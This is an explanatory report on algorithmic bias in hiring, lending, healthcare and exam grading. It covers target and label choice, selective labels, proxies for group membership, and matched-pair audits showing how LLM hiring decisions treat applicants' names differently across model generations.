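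In a survey of applicants, 5.98% of those interviewed by a recruiter reported gender discrimination, compared with 3.30% of those interviewed by the AI. Only 14% of the people who received the survey completed it, and the question measured what applicants felt had happened. Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, an interview with Jabarian, reports no evidence that the human recruiters discriminated. If so, the AI nearly halved perceived discrimination at a firm where there may have been little real discrimination to remove. Perceptions still matter, because people who expect unfair treatment may not apply.

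Another limit of the design is that the recruiter who conducted a human interview also judged it, whereas a recruiter who had never spoken to the applicant judged each AI interview. Some of the effect could therefore come from separating the interviewer from the judge, which a firm could do without AI by using two people. Recruiters also knew which interviews the AI had conducted. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured jobs best. After the study ended, he accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm.

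### People who drop out before anyone judges them

A fair score doesn't help applicants who drop out before they are scored. In their 2026 experiment, Avery and colleagues told all applicants that they had passed the first stage, then randomly varied the next step. Of those who only had to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Of those asked to join a live video call with an interviewer, 68% took part, though this group had only 94 people. Of those asked to complete a recorded interview, 40% did so. Requiring a recorded interview instead of a simple confirmation therefore cut continuation by 45 percentage points, or 53%.

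Well-qualified applicants dropped out too. Among those whose CVs scored in the top quarter, 89% confirmed their interest but only 40% completed a recorded interview. Women and men were equally likely to confirm their interest, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely to complete an interview. These applicants dropped out before any human or machine had evaluated them.

To find out why, the researchers showed 606 people job adverts that matched their skills and asked them to imagine being invited to an interview. Those who imagined a recorded interview thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for a live one, so they expected more competition. They also rated the process as less fair. People who expected more competition or thought the process less fair said they were less likely to complete the interview.

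The researchers told some applicants that AI would assess their recorded interview and others that the hiring team would. This mattered much less, with no significant effect on completion overall or on the gap between men and women. In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, Avery and colleagues found that announcing AI assessment closed 36% of the gender gap in completed applications, because more women and fewer men finished.

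Live AI interviews seem to put applicants off less than recorded ones. Among the Philippine applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI, and only about 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to it. The jobs and countries differ too much for a strict comparison. An employer that wants to know whether automation has reduced bias has to count the applicants who leave as well as those the system scores.

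### Automated lending without credit risk

In ordinary lending it is hard to tell prejudice from caution, because a bank that rejects an applicant can say it expected a loss. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by studying the Paycheck Protection Program, a US scheme that supported small businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders issued the loans, but the federal government guaranteed them in full, and a formula based on payroll set their size. Lenders received far more applications than they could process, and the government largely let them decide whom to serve first.

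The automation here was clerical, with software taking in applications and checking payroll documents but not predicting who would repay. The most automated lenders were online "fintech" companies, which made 17.4% of all loans but 53.6% of the loans to Black-owned businesses. Most lenders also differed in other ways, so a more convincing comparison is between small banks that automated partway through the scheme and similar banks that did not. The share of loans going to Black-owned businesses at the banks that automated rose by 6 percentage points relative to the others, from a starting level of 4.4%.

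Howell and colleagues identify three mechanisms, two of which don't involve prejudice. The first is that automation makes small loans profitable. A lender earned 5% on loans of up to $350,000, so a $10,000 loan brought in $500. If a bank spends $600 in staff time on each application, it loses $100 on that loan but makes $4,400 on a $100,000 loan. If an automated lender spends $60 per application, it makes money on both. Black-owned businesses were more likely to need small loans, so a bank that cared only about profit would have served fewer of them. The second is that automated lenders also reached areas with few bank branches, where more of the businesses were Black-owned.

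The third mechanism is that automation leaves less room for staff to discriminate. Comparing loans of similar size to similar businesses in similar places reduces the 6-point increase to 4.3 points. The increase was larger in areas with more racial animus, as one would expect if staff prejudice had been holding down the number of loans. The researchers measured animus with six indicators, including racist internet searches and tests of bias.

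Another test used some 280,000 applications that an online marketplace routed to lenders almost at random. At conventional lenders, Black-owned businesses were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get a loan than otherwise similar businesses. There was no gap at fintech lenders. Black-owned businesses sent to a conventional lender were also 5.8 percentage points more likely to end up with no loan from the scheme at all.

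This is strong evidence that automating a step can remove human bias from it, but the study has some weaknesses. The researchers mostly inferred owners' race from names and locations, though their results also held for owners who had stated their race. One researcher works for a company that processes financial documents for lenders. The larger limit is that the guarantee that made human prejudice visible also removed the need to predict repayment, so the results can't show how a system that scores credit risk would treat the same businesses.

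### What remains of the first premise

The argument for bias-free optimisation assumes that unfair differences come from human discretion and prejudice. This is true of some differences. Job applications with identical qualifications got fewer callbacks under a Black name, and the racial gap in loan approvals was absent at lenders that had automated the process. But fixed costs and a lack of branches also kept loans from Black-owned businesses, and a recorded interview put off more women than men before anyone could judge them.

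A weaker version of the premise is true. Human discretion causes some unfair differences, and automation can remove those that arise in the step it replaces. How much it removes depends on what replaces discretion. The loan software checked documents against a fixed rule and did not learn from past decisions, whereas software that ranks job applicants usually learns its rule from records of how people treated earlier applicants.

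## How the choice of target and past data carry bias into a model

The third premise of the argument for bias-free optimisation is that the data are a record of facts. They usually are, but developers use them to answer other questions, such as who would do a job well, who needs medical care or where people want to travel. Even accurate data can give misleading answers to these questions.

### Labels that record past decisions

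Suppose a firm gets 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and would hire 30 people from each if it interviewed everyone. Its recruiters prefer group A. They interview 40 people from A and 10 from B, without otherwise picking the better ones, and the firm hires 12 and 3 of them. A developer could turn this history into labels in three ways. If the inputs let the model tell the groups apart, even through a proxy such as a postcode, its average scores will be:

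| Label | Training data | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Got an interview" | All 200 applicants | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| "Got the job", with 0 for anyone who had no interview | All 200 applicants | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| "Got the job" | The 50 who had interviews | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Every label here is true, but only the last set keeps the recruiters' preference out of the scores. Li, Raymond and Bergman point out in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020) that the other two approaches are common in screening software, and that both treat a recruiter's decision as if it showed how good that decision was. They cite work by Rambachan and Roth showing that such labels tend to produce more bias against racial minorities.

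Even the last approach relies on human judgement, because managers decide whom to hire after the interview. If they turned down half of the suitable candidates from group B, the model's score for the group would be 0.15.

Amazon built and later abandoned a recruiting tool that, according to Li and colleagues, penalised résumés containing the term "women", as in "captain of women's crew team". A model can learn such a rule from records of hiring mostly men, even if no one tells it to consider sex.

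### Outcomes that exist only for the people a firm chose

If the firm trains a model only on people who had interviews, it never finds out how the other 150 would have done. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. It also affects software that learns from a client's current employees, as software from the assessment company pymetrics did.

The missing outcomes can distort a model in either direction. Suppose 100 philosophy graduates apply to be data analysts, and ten of them are good enough to hire. Recruiters interview only five, all with impressive portfolios that the database doesn't record, and the firm hires four. The success rate for philosophy graduates in the data is 80%, but the true rate is 10%. If the recruiters had instead interviewed five friends of the staff as a favour and hired none, the rate in the data would be 0%.

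Even when recruiters don't select in this way, they leave little data on groups they rarely interview. If a firm hires 3 out of 10 interviewees from one group and 300 out of 1,000 from another, the estimated hiring rate is 0.30 for both. But the true rate for the first group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, while the rate for the second is probably between 0.27 and 0.33. A model that only picks the highest estimates doesn't account for this difference in uncertainty.

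### A résumé screen that values learning

Li and colleagues tested what happens when a model takes the uncertainty into account. They used 88,666 applications that a Fortune 500 company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters reject 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and only about one interview in ten leads to a hire. The researchers trained two models on the applications from 2016 and 2017, then worked out whom each would have interviewed in 2018 and 2019 if it could offer as many interviews as the recruiters did.

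One model used *supervised learning*, the standard method of fitting a formula to labelled past cases, to estimate the probability that the company would hire an applicant after an interview. It picked the applicants with the highest estimates. Its accuracy was modest. It ranked an interviewee the company hired above one it didn't 64% of the time.

The other model treated hiring as a *bandit problem*, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In the standard version, a gambler chooses between several slot machines with unknown payouts. Playing the machine that has paid best so far is *exploitation*. Trying a less familiar one is *exploration*, which may cost money now but shows the gambler where to play later. To balance the two, the model followed an *upper-confidence-bound* rule, which scores each applicant at the optimistic end of the plausible range:

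score(*x*) = *p̂*(*x*) + *α* × *B*(*x*), where *B*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *x̄*)′ *V*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̄*)]

Here *x* lists the applicant's characteristics, *p̂*(*x*) is the estimated probability of a hire, and *B*(*x*) is an exploration bonus. The bonus is large if the applicant is far from the average, *x̄*, on characteristics that vary little in the training data. The matrix *V* measures that variation by adding up (*xⱼ* − *x̄*)(*xⱼ* − *x̄*)′ over the past cases *j*. The researchers set the weight *α* to 1.96, a value often used for 95% confidence intervals.

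The rule is easier to follow with a single characteristic. Suppose the training data contain 2,500 interviewees, of whom 10% attended a community college, so that *x* is 1 for them and 0 for everyone else. Then *V* = 250 × 0.9² + 2,250 × 0.1² = 225, and its square root is 15. The bonus for someone who attended a community college is 1.96 × 0.9/15 = 0.118, and for anyone else it is 1.96 × 0.1/15 = 0.013. If the estimated chances of a hire are 0.05 and 0.12, the scores come out as follows:

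| Applicant | Estimate | Score after 2,500 interviews | Score after 10,000 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended community college | 0.05 | 0.168 | 0.109 |
| Did not | 0.12 | 0.133 | 0.127 |

With 2,500 interviews, the model ranks the applicant from the less familiar background higher. If the proportions and estimates stay the same as the data grow, the bonuses shrink and the ranking reverses. So exploration gives people from unfamiliar backgrounds a chance to show what they can do, but it keeps favouring them only if the results are good.

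The two models made very different selections:

| | Recruiters | Supervised learning | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviewees | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of interviewees the company would hire | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. Their share of interviews was about a third of that figure under the supervised model and nearly twice that figure under the exploring model. But women did better under both models than with the recruiters, so the supervised model did not widen every existing gap.

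The hire rates for the models are estimates because recruiters had never interviewed many of the applicants the models picked. Li and colleagues filled the gap by reweighting the applicants who were interviewed, so that if recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants of a certain type, each interviewee counted as 20 people. This is valid only if recruiters did not choose using information missing from the data, such as the portfolios in the earlier example. The researchers could check this because the company assigned applicants to screeners at random and some screeners were much stricter than others. If screeners were spotting talent that the data missed, the strict ones should have picked better candidates, but their picks fared no better.

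Another check needs no reweighting because it covers only people who had real interviews. The researchers looked at cases where the supervised model's preferences differed from the recruiters' apparent preferences. In these cases, the company hired 17–20% of the people the model preferred and 5–8% of those the recruiters preferred.

Li and colleagues conclude that a firm need not choose between diversity and quality. The exploring model improved on the company's recruiters in both. Its estimated hire rate over 16 months was about five percentage points lower than the supervised model's, though the two models performed about equally well among people who were actually interviewed.

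The study defines "quality" as receiving and accepting a job offer, so the target still reflects managers' decisions. Before the study, Black and Hispanic applicants submitted 13% of the applications and received under 5% of the jobs. The data can't show how much of that gap came from prejudice. Performance ratings would be a better test, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had them.

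When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Most applicants were Asian, so the original model gave little bonus for being Asian, a familiar characteristic. Without that information, these applicants' less common education and work histories counted for more.

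### When a model's choices create its next data

After every 100 applicants, the researchers retrained the supervised model, adding the outcomes of applicants it had picked and recruiters had also interviewed. This doesn't necessarily correct a mistake, because a model that never picks a certain kind of person gets no further evidence about them.

Suppose a firm would hire 30% of interviewees from either of two groups. It has interviewed 100 people from group A and hired 30, and interviewed 10 from group B and hired one. With ten interviews, the firm would hire one person or none about 15% of the time by chance (0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.15). With 100 interviews, a hire rate of 10% or less would almost never happen. If a model estimates each group's chance of being hired from these results and recommends only people above 20%, it stops recommending group B, and its estimate for that group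 stays at 10%.

If the firm had hired five of the ten, it would have kept interviewing people from group B, and the estimate would have drifted down towards 0.3. Further interviews correct an estimate that is too high, but when an estimate is too low the firm stops interviewing that group, so the error remains. Small groups are most at risk because their estimates vary most. In this example the two groups are equally good, yet the model excludes one indefinitely.

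An exploration bonus is one remedy, and quotas may work similarly. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Miller that found temporary affirmative action can produce lasting gains in minority representation. One would expect this if employers had underestimated people they seldom hired.

Feedback can also keep public services where they already are. A bike-sharing scheme might have 40 bikes, each making one trip a day, and serve a rich district and a poor one where demand is 30 trips a day each. The operator starts with 30 bikes in the rich district and 10 in the poor one, so it records 30 trips and 10. A program that allocates bikes in proportion to recorded trips will send out 30 and 10 again the next day. Its forecasts of recorded trips are exactly right every day, but the poor district is always 20 bikes short.

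The operator can't find this error by measuring the program's accuracy. The operator could instead count how often people open the app and find no bike nearby, or move some bikes to the poor district for a few weeks and see whether people use them.

### Health spending as a stand-in for health need

The bike operator wanted to measure demand but used recorded trips because it had that data. Designers often make such substitutions, and the best-documented case is from American healthcare. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Stoyanovich (2024), in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness*, reprints the study as required reading for data science students.

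The program used a year of insurance records, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the extra help automatically, and the program prompted doctors to consider it for others above the 55th percentile. Cost was a reasonable target because one aim was to save money and sicker patients usually cost more to treat.

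By its own standard, which was cost, the program was almost unbiased. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But the Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

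Both findings hold because less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, on average $1,801 less a year for the same number of chronic illnesses. If a white patient's care costs $7,000, care for a Black patient with the same number of illnesses would cost about $5,200, and a cut-off of $6,000 would admit only the white patient. A more accurate forecast of costs would not help, because the difference in cost is real.

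Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the spending gap. Poor patients have trouble getting care even when insured, because of transport, work or childcare. Discrimination by doctors and patients' distrust of the health system may also contribute. To the extent that poverty causes the gap, the same target would probably underrate the needs of poor white patients too.

To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same inputs, again without race, and changed only the target. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model:

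| Target | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while each model still predicted the other outcomes reasonably well. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the original program's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%, far more than any of the trained models did.

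Human review made little difference to the racial mix of patients enrolled. Of the patients who enrolled after doctors considered the scores, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the program's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping everything else the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is good evidence that the target caused most of the bias and that a better target did not remove all of it.

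The remedy depended on having health records to check the cost predictions against. In other fields a better target may be harder to find. Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing software predicts recorded crime, which depends partly on whom the police watch, and that credit scores predict outcomes related to income, which reflect unequal pay. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, propose a way to look for such problems in the data before anyone builds a model. Their measure is based on learning curves, which show how a model's performance changes as it gets more data.

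### Class and the school a student attends

Class is harder to study than race or sex because many datasets don't record it, but it can still affect a model. Li and colleagues mention an audit that found one résumé-screening model most strongly favoured applicants named Jared and those who had played lacrosse at school. They suggest that a model may favour lacrosse players because social background has helped people get hired in the past. In healthcare, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites studies in which predictions of intensive care deaths, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks were worse for people of lower socioeconomic status.

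Because of COVID-19, the government cancelled England's summer exams in 2020, including A levels, which 18-year-olds take and universities use for admission. Schools instead sent in a grade for each student and a ranking of the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then had exam boards adjust the results with a statistical model, described in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (Ofqual, 2020).

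Ofqual aimed to make grades fair. Some schools graded more generously than others, so identical students could have received different grades. Most schools graded optimistically, which would have raised the share of A-level entries with an A*, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%.

For each school and subject, the model predicted the share of students who would get grade *k* or better:

*P_k* = *c_k* + *r*(*q_k* − *p_k*)

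The starting point, *c_k*, is the share of the school's recent students who achieved that grade, measured over three years for A levels. The term in brackets adjusts for a stronger or weaker year group. It is the share expected from this year's students, given their earlier exam results and the national pattern (*q_k*), minus the share that would have been expected from the school's past students (*p_k*). The weight *r* depends on how many students had earlier results on record.

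In Ofqual's example, a school has 35 students in a subject, and 6.7% of its past students received an A*. This year's group was slightly stronger, so the prediction was 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) = 7.9%. That is 2.8 students, and the top three in the school's ranking got an A*. The model predicted that 96.9% would pass, so the student ranked last failed. The calculation did not use the grade the school had proposed for that student. Exam boards later made a final adjustment to correct the national totals.

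If nobody at a school had received an A* in three years and this year's group had earlier results similar to those of past groups, then *c_k* = 0 and *q_k* = *p_k*, so the predicted share of A* grades was zero. Before the final adjustment, even an exceptional student ranked first at that school could not get an A*, although they could have earned one in the exam in a normal year.

Past results are a poor guide to how a handful of students will do, so where a school had fewer than about 15 students in a subject, the model gave more weight to the school's own grades, which tended to be generous. In Latin, where small classes are common, the share of A* grades was 19.2 percentage points above the statistical prediction, compared with a difference of 0.2 points in mathematics.

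Overall, the process lowered 39% of the A-level grades that schools had proposed and raised about 2%. Compared with the previous year's results, every type of school gained, but by different amounts:

| Type of school | Grade A or above, 2019 | Grade A or above, 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | 4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | 2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | 1.7 |
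| Selective secondary | 36.0% | 37.2% | 1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | 0.3 |

Private schools gained the most in percentage points, probably in large part because they tend to have smaller classes. But private schools and comprehensives both improved by about a tenth relative to where they started, and comprehensives gained slightly more at grade C or above (2.5 points compared with 2.3). The colleges gained only 0.3 points on each measure.

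In its executive summary, Ofqual reported no evidence that the process had introduced bias. When choosing a model, it had tested whether predictions for past years were less accurate at schools with more disadvantaged students, and whether changes in a school's intake affected its results more than in a normal year. It found only small effects. But a model can pass both tests by reproducing the existing gap between schools, so the tests could show that the model would not widen the gap, but not that each student's grade was fair.

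In tests on 2019 data that left out very small groups, the model was accurate to within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of the 55 A-level subjects. But an error of one grade can matter a great deal to a student who needs an A to take up a university place.

The other UK nations used similar methods, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review of the use of models* says the regulators had to abandon their algorithms because of "significant inconsistencies" in the results. In England the decision came on 17 August, according to a notice on the regulator's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Each student then received the higher of the school's grade and the calculated one, according to *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Students no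 longer lost marks because of their school's record, but the final results included the optimism in schools' grades that the model was meant to remove.

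## Equal treatment: hiding group membership and testing matched applicants

If past records can teach a model to favour one group, an obvious safeguard is to stop the model from knowing which group anyone belongs to. The aim is *equal treatment*: a decision treats someone equally if it would stay the same when only the person's group changed. Write *g* for the group and *x* for everything else the system uses. Equal treatment then requires

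decision(*x*, A) = decision(*x*, B) for every *x*

Breaking this condition is called disparate treatment. A developer can try to guarantee equal treatment by withholding *g*, which researchers call *blindness* or "fairness through unawareness". An outsider can test for disparate treatment with a *matched-pair audit*, submitting two cases that differ only in a cue to group membership.

### Why deleting race or sex doesn't hide it

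A system that never receives *g* meets the condition automatically, but it can still select one group far more often than the other. Imagine a city where most of group A lives in the north and most of group B in the south. A firm has hired 40% of its applicants from group A and 10% of those from group B, wherever they lived. A developer deletes the group column and trains a model on postcode alone:

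| | Group A | Group B | Hired overall | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 32 of 80 hired | 2 of 20 hired | 34 of 100 | 0.34 |
| South | 8 of 20 hired | 8 of 80 hired | 16 of 100 | 0.16 |

With a threshold of 0.25, the firm recommends everyone from the north and nobody from the south. It therefore recommends 80% of group A and 20% of group B, the same four-to-one ratio as in its past hiring. Within each postcode, the rule treats both groups identically. Postcode is unrelated to ability here, and it improves the model's predictions only because it correlates with group membership.

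*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) uses the term *redundant encoding* for replacing a test for group membership with a test for something else that works almost as well. The best-known case is redlining, in which a business refuses to serve certain neighbourhoods. According to the paper, months of online activity may also reveal someone's group, even if nobody set out to record it.

The developer could delete the postcode too, but this stops working when there are many inputs. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which were slightly more common among American women than men. One such clue is a weak predictor of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains hundreds, which together can predict it much better.

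A short calculation shows how quickly weak clues add up. Take two groups of equal size and *n* independent measurements, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The groups' averages differ by only 0.2 on each measurement. If we add up all *n*, the gap between the averages grows to 0.2*n*, but the standard deviation grows only to √*n*. The best guess puts the dividing line halfway between the averages, which is 0.1*n*/√*n* = 0.1√*n* standard deviations from each. The share of correct guesses is therefore Φ(0.1√*n*), where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a point:

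| Number of measurements | 1 | 25 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses of group | 54% | 69% | 84% | 98% |

Real inputs overlap, so accuracy usually rises more slowly than this. But if group membership helps predict the target, fitting the model will give weight to whatever combination of inputs acts as a proxy for it.

### Group membership in the wording of a résumé

Many public employers remove names, gender and nationality from applications before anyone reads them. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested how much the rest of a résumé still reveals about an applicant's background. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. The versions differed only in a final section on things like community work and interests. One version had no cue to background, and the other 30 suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese,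 Indian or Vietnamese background, some openly and some faintly. Earlier research had attributed most of the remaining cues to the languages applicants listed, so every résumé listed only English.

Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then read each résumé and named a background or answered that they could not determine it. The study measured *target-group recovery*, the share of résumés for which a model named the background the researchers had written in. It averaged 0.757. Every model scored 1.000 with the most explicit cues, while scores ranged from 0.086 to 0.690 with the faintest.

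The average depends on how many strong and weak cues the researchers chose to include, so it does not estimate how often a model could identify real applicants' backgrounds. The scores for weak cues are more informative, and they show that the same redacted résumé may be nearly anonymous to one model but not to another.

A model that can infer someone's background doesn't necessarily use it. When Chen and Xiao asked the models to score the résumés for a job, any effect common to the minority backgrounds was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. They couldn't learn much about shortlisting, because most of the models shortlisted everybody.

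Software that writes résumés can also add cues that the applicant never supplied. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company, paired each with 40 names and had language models write the résumés. They then removed the names and personal details and neutralised gendered job titles, so that *Beraterin*, a female consultant, became *Berater*. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies could still reliably distinguish résumés written for men's names from those written for women's. Both sets were based on the same profiles, so the difference came from the models' choice of words, which remains when an employer removes the name. The classifier was much less successful at separating German from Turkish names.

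### When blindness helps and when it does harm

Hiding group membership imperfectly can still be better than not hiding it at all. If the model in the postcode example had used each applicant's group, it would have scored group A at 0.40 and group B at 0.10, and the firm would have recommended all of group A and none of group B. Deleting the group column reduced the gap in recommendation rates from 100 percentage points to 60.

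*Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) found similar effects in real data on income and employment from the United States and Switzerland. Removing sex, race or citizenship from the inputs cut the gap in selection rates by roughly 15% to 80%, depending on the data and the type of model. Accuracy never fell by as much as 1%, and sometimes rose.

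The gap can shrink this much with so little loss because most of the change affects borderline cases. In *logistic regression*, a common method, the model adds up points for each input and converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Belonging to a group adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. Höltgen and Oliver give an example in which a shift of 0.75 points separates a probability of 0.90 from one of 0.95. In the steep middle of the curve, the same shift separates 0.50 from 0.68. If the threshold is 0.5, the system accepts people in the favoured group who score between 0.50 and 0.68, but would reject otherwise similar people in the other group.

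Decisions about people near the threshold have little effect on accuracy. If 100 people each have a 48% chance of the outcome, rejecting them all would be correct for about 52 of them and selecting them all for about 48, so changing all 100 decisions would result in only about four fewer correct ones.

In census data from New York, a model used education and sex to predict who earned at least $50,000. It required a master's degree for women but only an associate's degree (usually a two-year qualification) for men. Removing sex from the inputs eliminated that difference and lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 69.9%.

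Austria's employment service planned to use a model of this kind to sort job seekers by their chances of finding work, and to offer expensive training only to those in the middle. Being a woman lowered the score, and caring responsibilities lowered it further, but only for women. The model put 5% of women and 3% of men in the lowest group. Its defenders said it reflected people's real chances in the labour market.

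Höltgen and Oliver couldn't get the Austrian data, so they reconstructed the problem with Swiss records. A flexible model that used each person's sex put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in the lowest group. Without that information, the figures were 6.1% and 4.5%, and the model ranked people almost as well. So one can't justify the larger gap by saying that it reflects people's real chances.

Hiding group membership does harm when the groups differ in a way that matters to the decision. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, according to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), so COMPAS, a risk score that ignored sex, overstated the risk for women. If 80 men and 20 women have the same record, and 48 of the men (60%) and 8 of the women (40%) would reoffend, a model that ignores sex gives everyone the overall rate of 56%. This is 16 points too high for the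 women and 4 points too low for the men. A judge who detains anyone above 50% would then detain the women because most people with their record are men. Wisconsin avoids this error by using separate risk tools for men and women.

In both cases, removing sex moved the scores of men and women towards a shared average. This helped women in employment, where their recorded outcomes were worse than men's, and hurt them in reoffending, where their outcomes were better. Whether the shift corrects an error or creates one depends on why the records differ, but the model would fit them in the same way whatever the reason. If women's lower hiring rate comes from prejudice, an employer has good reason not to let the model learn it. If their lower reoffending rate is real, a court that ignores it will treat many women as more dangerous than they are.

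### Matched pairs and a reversal between generations

Employers increasingly give whole applications to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, so they can't hide group membership by deleting a single column. Researchers test these models with the method that Kline and colleagues used on employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of fictitious applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. Applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Fourteen models judged each applicant separately, answering "yes" or "no" to whether they should get a phone interview.

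Pairs in which both applicants got the same answer don't affect the gap. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant got a "yes", and *c* is the number in which only the Black-named applicant did, the gap is

(*b* − *c*) / number of pairs

For GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, this is (953 − 443)/24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. If names made no systematic difference, each of the 1,396 split pairs would be equally likely to favour either applicant. We would then expect about 698 to favour the White-named applicant, give or take about 19. The actual count of 953 is far outside that range.

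No later model had a significant gap in the same direction. Nine of the 13 favoured Black names, although for two of them the evidence was weak, and four showed no clear gap. These five models illustrate the range:

| Model | Released | Only White-named applicant chosen | Only Black-named applicant chosen | Gap in favour of White names (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 2.12 |
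| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women, one by 5.80 points.

All of these models are products of optimisation, and they judged the same applications. Since their gaps ran in opposite directions, the direction of bias must depend on how developers built each model, not on the use of optimisation itself. Gao and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from *post-training*, in which developers adjust a model that has already learned from large amounts of text, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. Early models may have reproduced a preference for White names found in the text, and later post-training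 may have overcorrected before coming closer to neutral. In order of release, OpenAI's four models had racial gaps of 2.12, −0.61, −0.16 and −0.14 points, which fits this account. The race and sex gaps also tended to move together, as would be expected if the same adjustment affected both.

The audit can't establish that post-training was the cause. Its only evidence about older models comes from GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023. Successive models also differ in other ways, including their training text and size. Two of Meta's Llama models, released four months apart, had gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points in favour of Black names, and one was almost nine times the size of the other. At least one recent model, GLM-5.1, is not neutral. A better test would run the same audit on a single model before and after post-training.

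GPT-3.5-turbo also answered "yes" for 91% of applicants, which few real employers could do. The experiment doesn't show how large its gap would have been if it had been limited to one applicant in ten.

### No average gap, but different decisions

GPT-5.4-mini had almost no average gap, but it gave different answers to the two applicants in 871 + 904 = 1,775 pairs, or 7.4% of the total. Equal treatment applies to each decision, so if the names caused these differences, the model violated it 1,775 times, and the violations nearly cancelled out between the groups.

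Names may not have caused all of the splits. A language model can give different answers to the same request, even at settings meant to prevent this. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, call the rate of such changes the *noise floor*. They cite a test in which a clinical system took a different action in 8.7% of repeated cases. Gao and colleagues set their models to give the most likely answer each time and treated the decisions as fixed. To find out how many splits the names caused, they would have had to submit each application twice with the same name and subtract the number of decisions that changed anyway.

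Names can also affect a ranking without favouring any group. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) reports an experiment with software that ranks candidates by how well their profiles match a search. The researchers gave every candidate in a pool the same name, then replaced it with another name for all of them. The ranking could not favour one name over the other, but the top candidate changed in 17% of pools of 10 and 45.5% of pools of 50. Candidates who lose their places this way have a reason to complain, even though group averages would not reveal these changes.

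### Tests of newer models

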